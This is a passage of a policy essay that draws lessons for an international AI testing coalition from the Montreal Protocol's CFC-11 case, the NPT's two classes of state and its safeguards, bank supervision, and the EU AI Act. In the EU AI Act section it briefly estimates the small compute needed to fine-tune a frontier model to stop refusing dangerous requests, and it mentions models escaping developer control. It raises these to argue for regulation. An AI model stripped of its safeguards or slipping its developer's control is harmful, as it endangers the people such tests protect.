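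### CFC-11: a violation that governments had not reported

CFC-11 was a common foaming agent for insulation. After 2010 there should have been almost no new production anywhere. Scientists can check this without asking governments, because stations far from industry, in places such as Hawaii and the South Pole, have measured the gas for decades. It breaks down slowly, over about fifty years on average, so researchers can work out how much must have entered the air in a given year:

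*emissions = change in the total amount in the atmosphere + amount that broke down during the year*

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 was still falling, but only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen to about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, above the average for 2002 to 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but the leaks would have had to increase implausibly fast to explain the change. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Other pollutants that reached Hawaii along with the CFC-11 suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

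The following year Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed down the location using measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jump when the wind has passed over a source, and weather models can trace the air's path backwards. The researchers found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because the stations detect emissions from only some parts of the world.

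EIA's investigators had meanwhile spoken to foam companies in ten Chinese provinces, and eighteen companies acknowledged using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, returning to roughly their level before the rise. By then, emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level.

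This case shows that a state's own reports can miss what its companies are doing, even after the state has accepted the full duty and taken money to close its plants. It does not show that grace periods cause cheating, because China's grace period for CFCs had already ended. Grace periods create a different monitoring problem. In the 1990s, smugglers profited because CFCs were still legal in Article 5 states after developed states had banned them. The parties responded in 1997 by requiring every member to license imports and exports.

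The outside check also has gaps. At the November 2026 meeting the parties discussed HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, because the atmosphere contains more of it than governments' reports account for. They asked for more analysis and encouraged members to share data voluntarily. They also discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how the host countries would operate them.

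### A grace period for new testing institutes

In an AI coalition, a delay makes sense for duties that require staff. A deploying state with no AI regulator cannot collect incident reports on the day it joins, and it may need several years to train people to evaluate another country's tests.

The national ozone units are a good model for support. An AI fund could pay for a small office in each ministry, plus training and visits from experienced testers. These are incremental costs in the Montreal sense, since the state would not have them without the treaty, and they are fairly easy to calculate. The coalition could also accept tying these duties to funding, since it would lose only some incident reports for a while if the money came late.

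Most deploying states would have less leverage to demand such a fund than China and India had in 1990, because they have no large AI industry they could threaten to expand. Developer home states would pay only if they wanted the reports or wanted other governments to trust their tests.

### A state that gains a developer during its delay

Suppose a state without a frontier developer joins the coalition in 2028 and has until 2038 to comply with all the testing rules. In 2030 a company moves there and trains one of the world's most capable models. If the coalition had simply copied Article 5, the government would not have to make the company submit that model to tests until 2038. The delay would exempt the kind of model the coalition exists to test, and would give other developers a reason to move there too.

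The ozone layer could tolerate a ten-year delay because the damage built up gradually and the waiting states used fairly little of the ozone-depleting chemicals at first. With AI, even a much shorter delay would be too long, because a company can build a frontier data centre so quickly. For that reason, Finke recommends that states give only four months' notice before leaving an agreement to limit AI. A single AI release during a delay could also do harm that later compliance would not undo.

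Article 5's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person is a partial answer. An AI coalition could likewise allow a state extra time on condition that no company there trained a model above a set amount of compute without submitting it to tests. A more experienced member could do the testing while the state took several years to build its own institute. The ceiling should apply to each model, because a per-person limit would let a populous country host a very large training run, much as China kept its delay while leading the world in CFC production.

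### Substitutes, measurement and market access

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so a factory that gave up CFCs could go on making refrigerators. According to the secretariat's anniversary note, HFCs also had alternatives for many uses, though not all. A developer whose model fails a safety test may have nothing comparable to sell. It can add safeguards and try again, but if they don't work, it loses the income from the release. A fund could hardly promise to cover that loss, which would be hard to estimate and might mean paying billions of dollars to some of the world's richest companies.

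AI is also harder to measure from outside. CFC-11 is the same substance wherever it is released, and the wind carries it to other countries' instruments. A training run leaves traces in electricity use and chips, but these show at most how much computing took place, and two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. Finke describes a related trade-off, in which treaty conditions that are easy to verify tend to measure the risk less accurately. An AI coalition would therefore need inspectors or access to company records to find violations, whereas atmospheric scientists could detect CFC-11 emissions from a distant island. It would also need to work faster, since those emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the evidence.

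The trade rules transfer better, but only if the coalition controls enough of the market. Members could refuse market access to untested models from outside, much as some proposals would deny advanced chips to non-parties. They could also copy the exception in Article 4 and admit a model that passed the coalition's tests even if its developer's home state had not joined. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until states representing two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so outsiders faced losing most of their customers. If neither the United States nor China belonged to an AI coalition, refusing untested models would cut members off from nearly all the leading ones, and many governments would probably give in before the developers did.

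## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: two permanent classes of state

The climate and ozone agreements divided states mainly by wealth and by how much they polluted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) divides them by whether they had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. The five states that had done so have kept their weapons, and almost every other state has promised never to acquire any. With 191 parties, the treaty covers nearly every country, so people who want international controls on AI often cite it, and some draft AI agreements copy its two classes.

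### The 1967 line

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Five countries meet the definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Any other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. The date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush a test to qualify.

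The treaty counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France and China met that condition, so they joined as nuclear-weapon states even though they did not join until 1992. India exploded its first device in 1974 and could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Changing the date would require an amendment under Article VIII, which needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out nuclear inspections. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would let another state join their class.

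The two classes were not guaranteed to be permanent at first. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. The states without nuclear weapons could bargain over the extension until the 1995 conference made the treaty indefinite.

### What each class promised

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | Must not hand them over or help others to get them, but may keep their own | Must not make, receive or seek help in making them |
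| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Exports (Article III) | May supply nuclear material to states without weapons only if the IAEA can inspect it | The same |
| Peaceful use (Article IV) | A right to nuclear energy, and a duty to share technology if able | The same |
| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | The same |

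The treaty's text separates the two classes only over weapons and inspection, but in practice Articles IV and VI were what the five nuclear-weapon states offered in return for the other states' restraint. A country that gave up nuclear weapons and let inspectors in would get help with reactors, medicine and research (Article IV), and the five would work towards disarmament (Article VI). Some proposals for AI offer a similar exchange of access for restraint.

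The treaty is much more exact about the obligations of states without nuclear weapons than about those of the five nuclear-weapon states. A state joining without weapons must begin negotiating its inspection agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months. The five must pursue talks on ending the arms race "at an early date", but the treaty sets no deadline and appoints nobody to judge whether they are trying. Article IV promises the "fullest possible" exchange of technology without specifying who decides what is possible. This omission matters because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and suppliers have long been reluctant to share them.

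### Who has to let inspectors in

The IAEA's inspections and related checks are known as safeguards. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the government measures and declares all the nuclear material in the country. According to the tutorial from the non-profit NTI, inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find, and cameras and seals record what happens between visits. The aim is to detect missing material before anyone can turn it into a weapon. Many states have also signed an optional additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared material.

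The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements instead. Each state offers some of its civilian sites, the IAEA selects a few to inspect, and the state may withdraw material from inspection under the agreement's terms. The IAEA's 2024 conclusion for these five states covered only "selected facilities". The agency reported that 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force that year. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, allow inspection only of particular sites and materials.

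The United States and Britain first offered to accept inspections voluntarily in 1967, largely to satisfy West Germany, Japan and other industrial states that feared inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. Voluntary offers partly address that concern, but the inspections don't show what the five nuclear-weapon states are doing with their weapons.

NPT inspectors spend most of their effort on states without nuclear weapons, because they are trying to detect when one of them starts to build one. An AI testing condition would apply mainly to states that already have the technology, because the tests are of the models themselves. A coalition that copied the NPT's rules would send inspectors to confirm that Chile had no frontier developer, while letting the United States and China choose which models to submit. American testing already resembles a voluntary offer, since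 the companies agree to it without being required to.

The five states that had built the bomb exempted themselves from the NPT's inspections, which weakens the treaty as evidence that powerful states will accept testing. Finke argues that governments accepted unprecedented inspections in the nuclear case because they believed the danger was grave, and might do the same for AI. That is plausible for the states that renounced the bomb, but the five that exempted themselves knew the most about the danger.

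The treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union began signing in 1987 are a better precedent for what is needed in AI than the NPT. They let each country inspect the other's missile sites on equal terms, and each accepted foreign inspectors because it could send its own. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, which suggests that such arrangements depend on relations between the two powers. American and Chinese developers are more likely to face compulsory tests if both governments agree to the same ones than if a larger group of countries asks only one of the governments to require them.

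### Lighter inspection for states with little to inspect

The IAEA inspects some states without nuclear weapons more than others, depending on what each is doing. For some of them, it now estimates how long the state would take to produce the material for a bomb by each possible route. It sorts the routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more, and inspects the shorter ones more often and more closely. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes this as a way to "differentiate between States without discrimination". By June 2025 the agency had applied the method to 45 states but had not yet assessed how it might apply to the five nuclear-weapon states.

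The Small Quantities Protocol is an older and simpler version of the same idea. It is added to a state's comprehensive agreement and suspends many of the agreement's inspection and reporting duties. Under the 1974 standard text, a state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a reactor or other nuclear facility and its total stock was below limits such as ten tonnes of natural uranium.

*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains a basic flaw in that text. The text suspended both a state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and the agency's power to inspect, so the agency could not check whether the state had little enough material to qualify. The agency granted the protocol as long as nothing it knew of contradicted the state's claim.

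In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol was a weakness and approved a new text, which requires states to send the initial report and allows inspectors to visit. A state must also tell the agency when it decides to build a nuclear facility. The protocol then stops operating, so the full duties return before there is a reactor to inspect, and the state cannot prevent this by refusing a change of status.

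The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, because each state had to agree to the change by exchange of letters. In 2020 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote to 31 states that still had the 1974 version. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia counted 26 such states in April 2022, and the agency counted 13 in June 2025, twenty years after the board's decision. Another 86 states had the revised text, so more than half of the states with comprehensive agreements had one version or the other.

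Many of these states are poor, have no nuclear regulator, and see no urgency in a letter about material they do not possess, so most of the delay probably had little to do with nuclear ambitions. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with a protocol had not given the IAEA a contact who would answer. But the agency cannot tell an inattentive government from one with something to hide, and it no longer draws any conclusion about states that still have the old text. The European Union was still urging the remaining states to change in June 2026, according to *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

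### Saudi Arabia gives up the protocol

Saudi Arabia signed up to the old text of the protocol in 2005, a few months before the board replaced that text. It kept the protocol as its nuclear plans grew, because it had not yet started up a reactor and so still qualified. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) reported that the kingdom hoped eventually to enrich uranium and had decided that September to accept full safeguards. A year later, the energy minister told the IAEA that the kingdom had made its formal request in July 2024 (VOA, 2024). The protocol ended on December 31, 2024 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy*, 2024).

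Saudi Arabia moved to heavier duties because of what it planned to do, not because of its wealth, and this is the kind of graduation that matters for AI. *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the move to the decision to use more nuclear energy. Saudi Arabia also had a diplomatic motive. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* treated the 2023 announcement as a concession in the negotiations over normal relations with Israel, so a state that wanted nothing from Washington might have waited longer.

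Graduation by consent took fifteen months from the announcement. That did little harm because reactors take years to build, but it would be far too slow for AI data centres. The revised protocol is the better model. A state without frontier developers could have light duties if it declared its large data centres when it joined, let inspectors check the declaration, and told the coalition as soon as it approved a site big enough for frontier training. The light duties would end with that approval, before any training began.

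Late paperwork from the other states would matter much less. Three NPT members without weapons still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in June 2025, long after the treaty's deadline. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, and nobody had treated either as a likely nuclear power in the meantime. A coalition would do better to focus on the few states where a developer might appear.

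### How well the treaty has worked

In 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel (which has never confirmed it) and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

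The treaty is only one reason that few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Bombs are also expensive, and many governments never wanted one. The treaty still gave governments some assurance that their neighbours were not secretly building bombs, which made it easier not to build their own.

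The treaty's weakest point is its exit clause. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain these events, but the other members cannot refuse. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, revived it in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, but this has not made North Korea give up any warheads. A country can train engineers and acquire equipment while it is a member, and keep both when it leaves.

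Iran may become the second state to leave the treaty. Its government says that Article IV entitles it to enrich uranium, and the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, have attacked its nuclear sites. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field inspections there in February 2026. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of parliament were discussing withdrawal in November. Ten days later, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by Iran's leaders.

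### The promises in Articles IV and VI

Developing countries complain that the five nuclear-weapon states and other exporters have not shared civilian nuclear technology as Article IV promises. After India's 1974 test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive equipment, even to treaty members in good standing. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states that lack full safeguards. India thus obtained much of what Article IV offers without giving up its weapons or joining the treaty, so countries that had done both could reasonably question what they had gained.

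Article IV has still brought some benefits. The Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European states without nuclear weapons, reported in a 2024 paper that 146 IAEA members had taken part in technical cooperation, including 35 of the least developed countries. Much of this work concerns cancer treatment, farming and water. The dispute is mainly about enrichment and the other steps that lead most directly to a bomb.

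The record on disarmament is also mixed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Nearly all the cuts came from American and Russian agreements to reduce arsenals far larger than either side needed, and neither country has committed to reaching zero. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI requires states to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The five nuclear-weapon states are not holding any such negotiations. China is enlarging its arsenal, and the others are modernising theirs.

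Frustration with Article VI led 122 states to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Unlike the NPT, it bans nuclear weapons for every member. Members without weapons must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty binds only states that had no weapons to give up. An AI coalition with equal testing duties but no members that are home to frontier developers would similarly bind only states with no frontier developers to test.

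### The failed conference of 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The conference that ended in New York on May 22, 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported that a sentence about Iran was a major cause. The American delegation insisted that the document say Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The United States had blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had blocked the 2022 document over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

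The five nuclear-weapon states argued openly about one another's arsenals but cooperated to strip the draft of specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened: the urgency of disarmament, criticism of larger and newer arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep weapons indefinitely. The final draft would still have arranged for members to discuss the five states' national reports in person at the next conference. Members did not adopt it, so they still have no such arrangement more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

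The failure changed no state's legal duties, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that other states would keep their promises indefinitely while the five neglected theirs. *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, argues that this perceived imbalance erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis does. The last three conferences only partly support that argument, since each broke down over a regional dispute. The imbalance may still explain why so few governments are willing to make concessions to save a final document.

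### Fixing who counts as a developer state

Defenders of the NPT's two classes can point to its membership. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, four states voted against it and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA. All 25 except India have since joined. Most governments gave up little by accepting the inequality, because they had no bomb programme to abandon, and they gained inspections of their neighbours. The two superpowers were unlikely to back a treaty that took their weapons away.

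In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) criticises a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to coordinate AI regulation among themselves. Ryan argues that a system for AI must include rivals as well as friends, as the nuclear treaty did, to identify where the risks are and be accepted as legitimate. The point about identifying risks is strong, because a coalition without China would miss much of frontier development. But the United States and the Soviet Union largely wrote the NPT between them and left their own arsenals uninspected. The treaty shows that rivals will join a system that restrains others, but it is much harder to get them to join one that tests their own companies.

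Critics object that the two classes reward the states that built nuclear weapons first, which Indian governments have called "nuclear apartheid". The definition allows a state that tested in 1964 to have the bomb but not one that tested in 1974, regardless of how responsibly either behaves. The NPT's defenders answer that the treaty exists to limit the number of nuclear-armed states, that any cut-off would have been arbitrary, and that a movable one would have invited more countries to build weapons.

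A fixed cutoff like the NPT's 1967 date would not work for a testing coalition. The NPT aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but a testing coalition can accept more developer home states as long as their models go through the tests. A fixed list of developer states would go out of date, as the climate lists did. If the founding text also reserved frontier training for the listed states, a latecomer could stay out, as India did with the NPT, and the coalition would have no right to test its models. No developer home state should therefore be able to veto updates to the definition, the way each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can veto a change to the 1967 date.

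A coalition might have to offer the first developer states a privilege, such as a larger say in how the tests work, to persuade them to join. Before signing, the other members should settle what those states must do in return. The NPT set a deadline for states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but the five nuclear-weapon states only had to promise to negotiate on disarmament. After the 1995 conference made the treaty permanent, the other members had little leverage to hold the five to that promise.

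## Bank supervision and the EU AI Act: duties that follow the activity

The climate, ozone and nuclear agreements all sorted states into classes, and each ran into trouble when a state outgrew its class. An activity-based rule instead has the same wording for every state and takes effect only where a defined activity occurs, such as training a model above a certain amount of compute. Chile and the United States could both promise to make any company that trains such a model submit it to tests, and for now the promise would require almost nothing of Chile. If a frontier developer moved to Chile, the duty would apply at once, without amending the agreement or updating a list of states.

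In two existing regimes, duties roughly follow the activity. Bank regulators adopted one after the 2008 financial crisis, and the EU wrote the other into its AI Act.

### Scoring the world's largest banks

In 2008 the failure of a few large banks damaged economies far from their home countries, and governments rescued other banks for fear of the same result. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, then designed extra rules for the banks that matter most to the world economy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, has published a list of these banks every year since 2011.

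The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how a bank gets onto the list. Regulators score it in five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. Most categories combine several indicators, and there are thirteen in all. Each indicator compares the bank with a sample that includes the world's 75 largest:

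*indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample × 10,000*

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures, for example, scores 300 for size. If it scored 250, 200, 150 and 100 in the other four categories, its overall score would be the average of the five, 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and higher scores put banks in higher groups, or "buckets".

The Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* sets the extra capital for each bucket as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. This capital must be shareholders' money, which can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating. The bank counts in the table come from the November 25, 2026 list, as reported in 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

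| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |

The bank in the example, with a score of 200 and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, would need €5 billion more capital than an ordinary bank. Regulators left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), listed banks must also hold debt that can absorb losses if they fail, plan how authorities could wind them down, and meet stricter expectations for managing risk.

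A bank that moves to a bucket with a higher capital requirement has twelve months to raise the capital. This is a form of graduation for companies, so it doesn't require reclassifying a country. China's Bank of Communications joined the list of global systemically important banks in 2023, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from the second bucket to the third in 2025, which raised its extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 2%. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, China is still in the group of countries with later deadlines.

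Supervisors may depart from the score in exceptional cases. A bank's home supervisor must give stronger reasons when it asks for a lower requirement than for a higher one, while other countries' supervisors need more evidence to raise the bank's requirement than to lower it. An AI coalition could borrow both rules, since a home state may want to protect its developer and a rival state may want to burden it.

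The 29 listed banks have their head offices in ten countries, with thirteen of the banks in the United States and China. Other countries still have duties, because the extra rules for listed banks come on top of minimum standards for every internationally active bank (FSB, 2025). Beneath those standards, the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) apply to all countries, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them to assess national supervisors. None of these standards is legally binding until a country writes it into its own law, so the regime is weaker evidence for a treaty than for a method of dividing duties.

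### Home and host supervisors

Large banks operate in many countries, so regulators had to decide who supervises what. In the Basel Committee's *Consolidated supervision* (2026), the home supervisor oversees the whole group worldwide, and a host supervisor oversees the group's operations in its own country.

How home and host supervisors divide their duties depends on the legal form of the foreign office. A branch is part of the parent bank, so the home supervisor is mainly responsible for its solvency (whether its assets cover its debts). The host usually takes the lead on the branch's liquidity (whether it has enough ready cash). A subsidiary is a separate local company. Home and host share responsibility for its solvency, and the host can make it hold extra capital if its failure would hurt the local economy.

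The Basel Committee (2024) also expects the home supervisor of a large international bank to run a "college", a standing group in which it shares information with the main host supervisors. The hosts must apply the same standards to foreign banks as to domestic ones.

Banking also has an equivalent to recognizing test results. Some banks calculate their capital needs with their own statistical models, which supervisors must approve. Under the Basel Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), a host supervisor may rely entirely on the home supervisor's approval work, particularly if the bank manages its risks centrally. The host may also refuse to do so, for instance because its own law does not allow it or because the home supervisor is not doing its job. If the host thinks home supervision is inadequate, it should discourage or forbid the bank's local business, or attach conditions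 to it.

Iceland is the best-known case of host countries relying on a weak home supervisor. European rules let a bank licensed in one country open branches in the others, on the assumption that its home supervisor was monitoring it. By 2008, Iceland's three largest banks had assets of roughly ten times the country's annual output. *Lessons from a collapse of a financial system*, a 2011 study of the crisis, describes the national supervisor as seriously understaffed and short of experience and political support. One of the banks, Landsbanki, had collected savings online in Britain and the Netherlands through branches, so Iceland's deposit insurance fund was responsible for covering those savings. When the banks collapsed that October, the fund had assets equal to 0.41% of the deposits it guaranteed, and the British and Dutch governments had to compensate savers.

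### Home and host duties for AI

The state where a developer is based corresponds to a bank's home supervisor, and a state that hosts the developer's models corresponds to the host supervisor. Frontier models resemble branches more than subsidiaries, because the same weights run in every data centre and head office decides what they can do. So it makes sense for the home state to lead the tests of the model itself. The hosting state is better placed to check what happens in the data centre, such as how well the operator protects the weights and whether the model running there is the one that passed the tests.

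This would resolve the uncertainty over Mistral's planned site in Sweden. France would be responsible for testing a model that Mistral trained there, Sweden would inspect the data centre, and both would belong to a college that shared the results. The banking rules also address companies that choose a home country for its lenient supervision. Supervisors may not license a "shell bank", meaning one that has no real management in the country where it is incorporated and belongs to no supervised group. A coalition could likewise refuse to treat a state as a developer's home if the company had only a registered address there.

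The comparison with banking is weaker when something goes wrong. A host country can make a foreign bank's subsidiary keep money inside the country, which protects local customers even if the parent fails, but no local reserve protects a country from a model that someone runs elsewhere to attack its hospitals. Governments also have a strong reason to supervise their own large banks, because they often pay for the rescue. An AI developer's home state may gain much of the tax revenue and prestige while the harm falls on other countries, so host countries have more reason to ask for evidence before they recognise the home state's tests.

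Like Iceland with its banks, a small state that attracted one very large AI developer might be unable to supervise it. The coalition should make recognition depend on how well the home state tests, and let a more experienced member take over when the home state cannot test adequately.

### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties for powerful models on the "provider", the company that develops or commissions a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, regardless of where that company is based. The provider's duties depend on the model, and the first test is training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

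Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to CSIS, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission's AI Office can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not.

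Providers can estimate compute from the chips they used or from the design of the model, two methods set out in the guidelines by the European Commission (2025). For common designs, the second method comes down to a simple formula:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

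A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the documentation and answers the authorities' questions, so officials can deal with someone under the jurisdiction of their own courts. Providers of openly published models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

Deployers, who use AI in their work, have separate and lighter duties. Most of these concern "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or medical diagnosis, and the rules for those uses do not apply yet. When they do, a hospital will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. It will not have to test whether the underlying model can help with biological weapons. But a deployer takes on a provider's duties, Hacker and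 colleagues explain, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a significant change to one, or repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt models that others have built. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and its duties then cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that this figure is an indication of when a change is significant, and that the original provider may keep its own duties. If the modifier cannot find out the original's compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

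The one-third rule spares thousands of small companies from duties they could not meet, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous changes. A company would need to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider by modifying the 400-billion-parameter model above. Training that model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using ten million tokens of examples, would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP by the same formula, or 500,000 times less.

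Hacker and colleagues had proposed treating anyone who removes a model's safeguards as a developer, whatever the cost. They objected on the same grounds to California's vetoed bill, which would have drawn the line at $10 million spent on fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, 2025), so the Commission could still decide that a cheap modification was significant. A coalition would do better to state in the rule itself that whoever removes the safeguards from a frontier model must submit the result to tests before releasing it.

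### Testing foreign developers through the market

The leading American developers have to evaluate their models under European law to sell them in the EU, even though no EU company leads the frontier. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

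The Act lets providers run their own evaluations, but the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice requires signatories to use outside evaluators. CSIS notes two exceptions, for a model similar to one already considered safe and for a provider that cannot find suitable experts. The second could cover many cases while few people can do this work. A coalition that wanted independent tests would have to write them into its condition of entry and allow fewer exceptions.

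It is harder to say how much the EU has changed what other governments require. CSIS doubts that American states copied EU rules. The same companies, researchers and campaigners took part in debates on both sides of the Atlantic, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, had already made training compute a common measure. But EU rules reach foreign developers whether or not other governments copy them, because developers must comply to access the EU market.

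The EU can keep an untested model out of its market, but its power is limited to that market. A developer that uses a model only in its own laboratories in California has not put it on the European market, although the model could still escape the developer's control or be stolen. A developer can also delay a European release or skip it. Its home state can overrule everyone else, as the American government did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and the EU cannot make that government let inspectors see a model.

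### The ICT4Peace proposal

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, applies the banking model directly to AI. The paper comes from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, which works on technology and international security. It starts from the worry that "sovereign AI" programmes will make international rules impossible, and replies that states need to agree on much less than people assume. It proposes three layers:

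- A binding core covers loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. It applies only to models above a threshold that combines compute with demonstrated capability.
- Below the core, states cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods, formats for incident reports, documentation and recognition of one another's assessments.
- Everything else, including rules on deployment, content, data and industrial policy, stays with each state.

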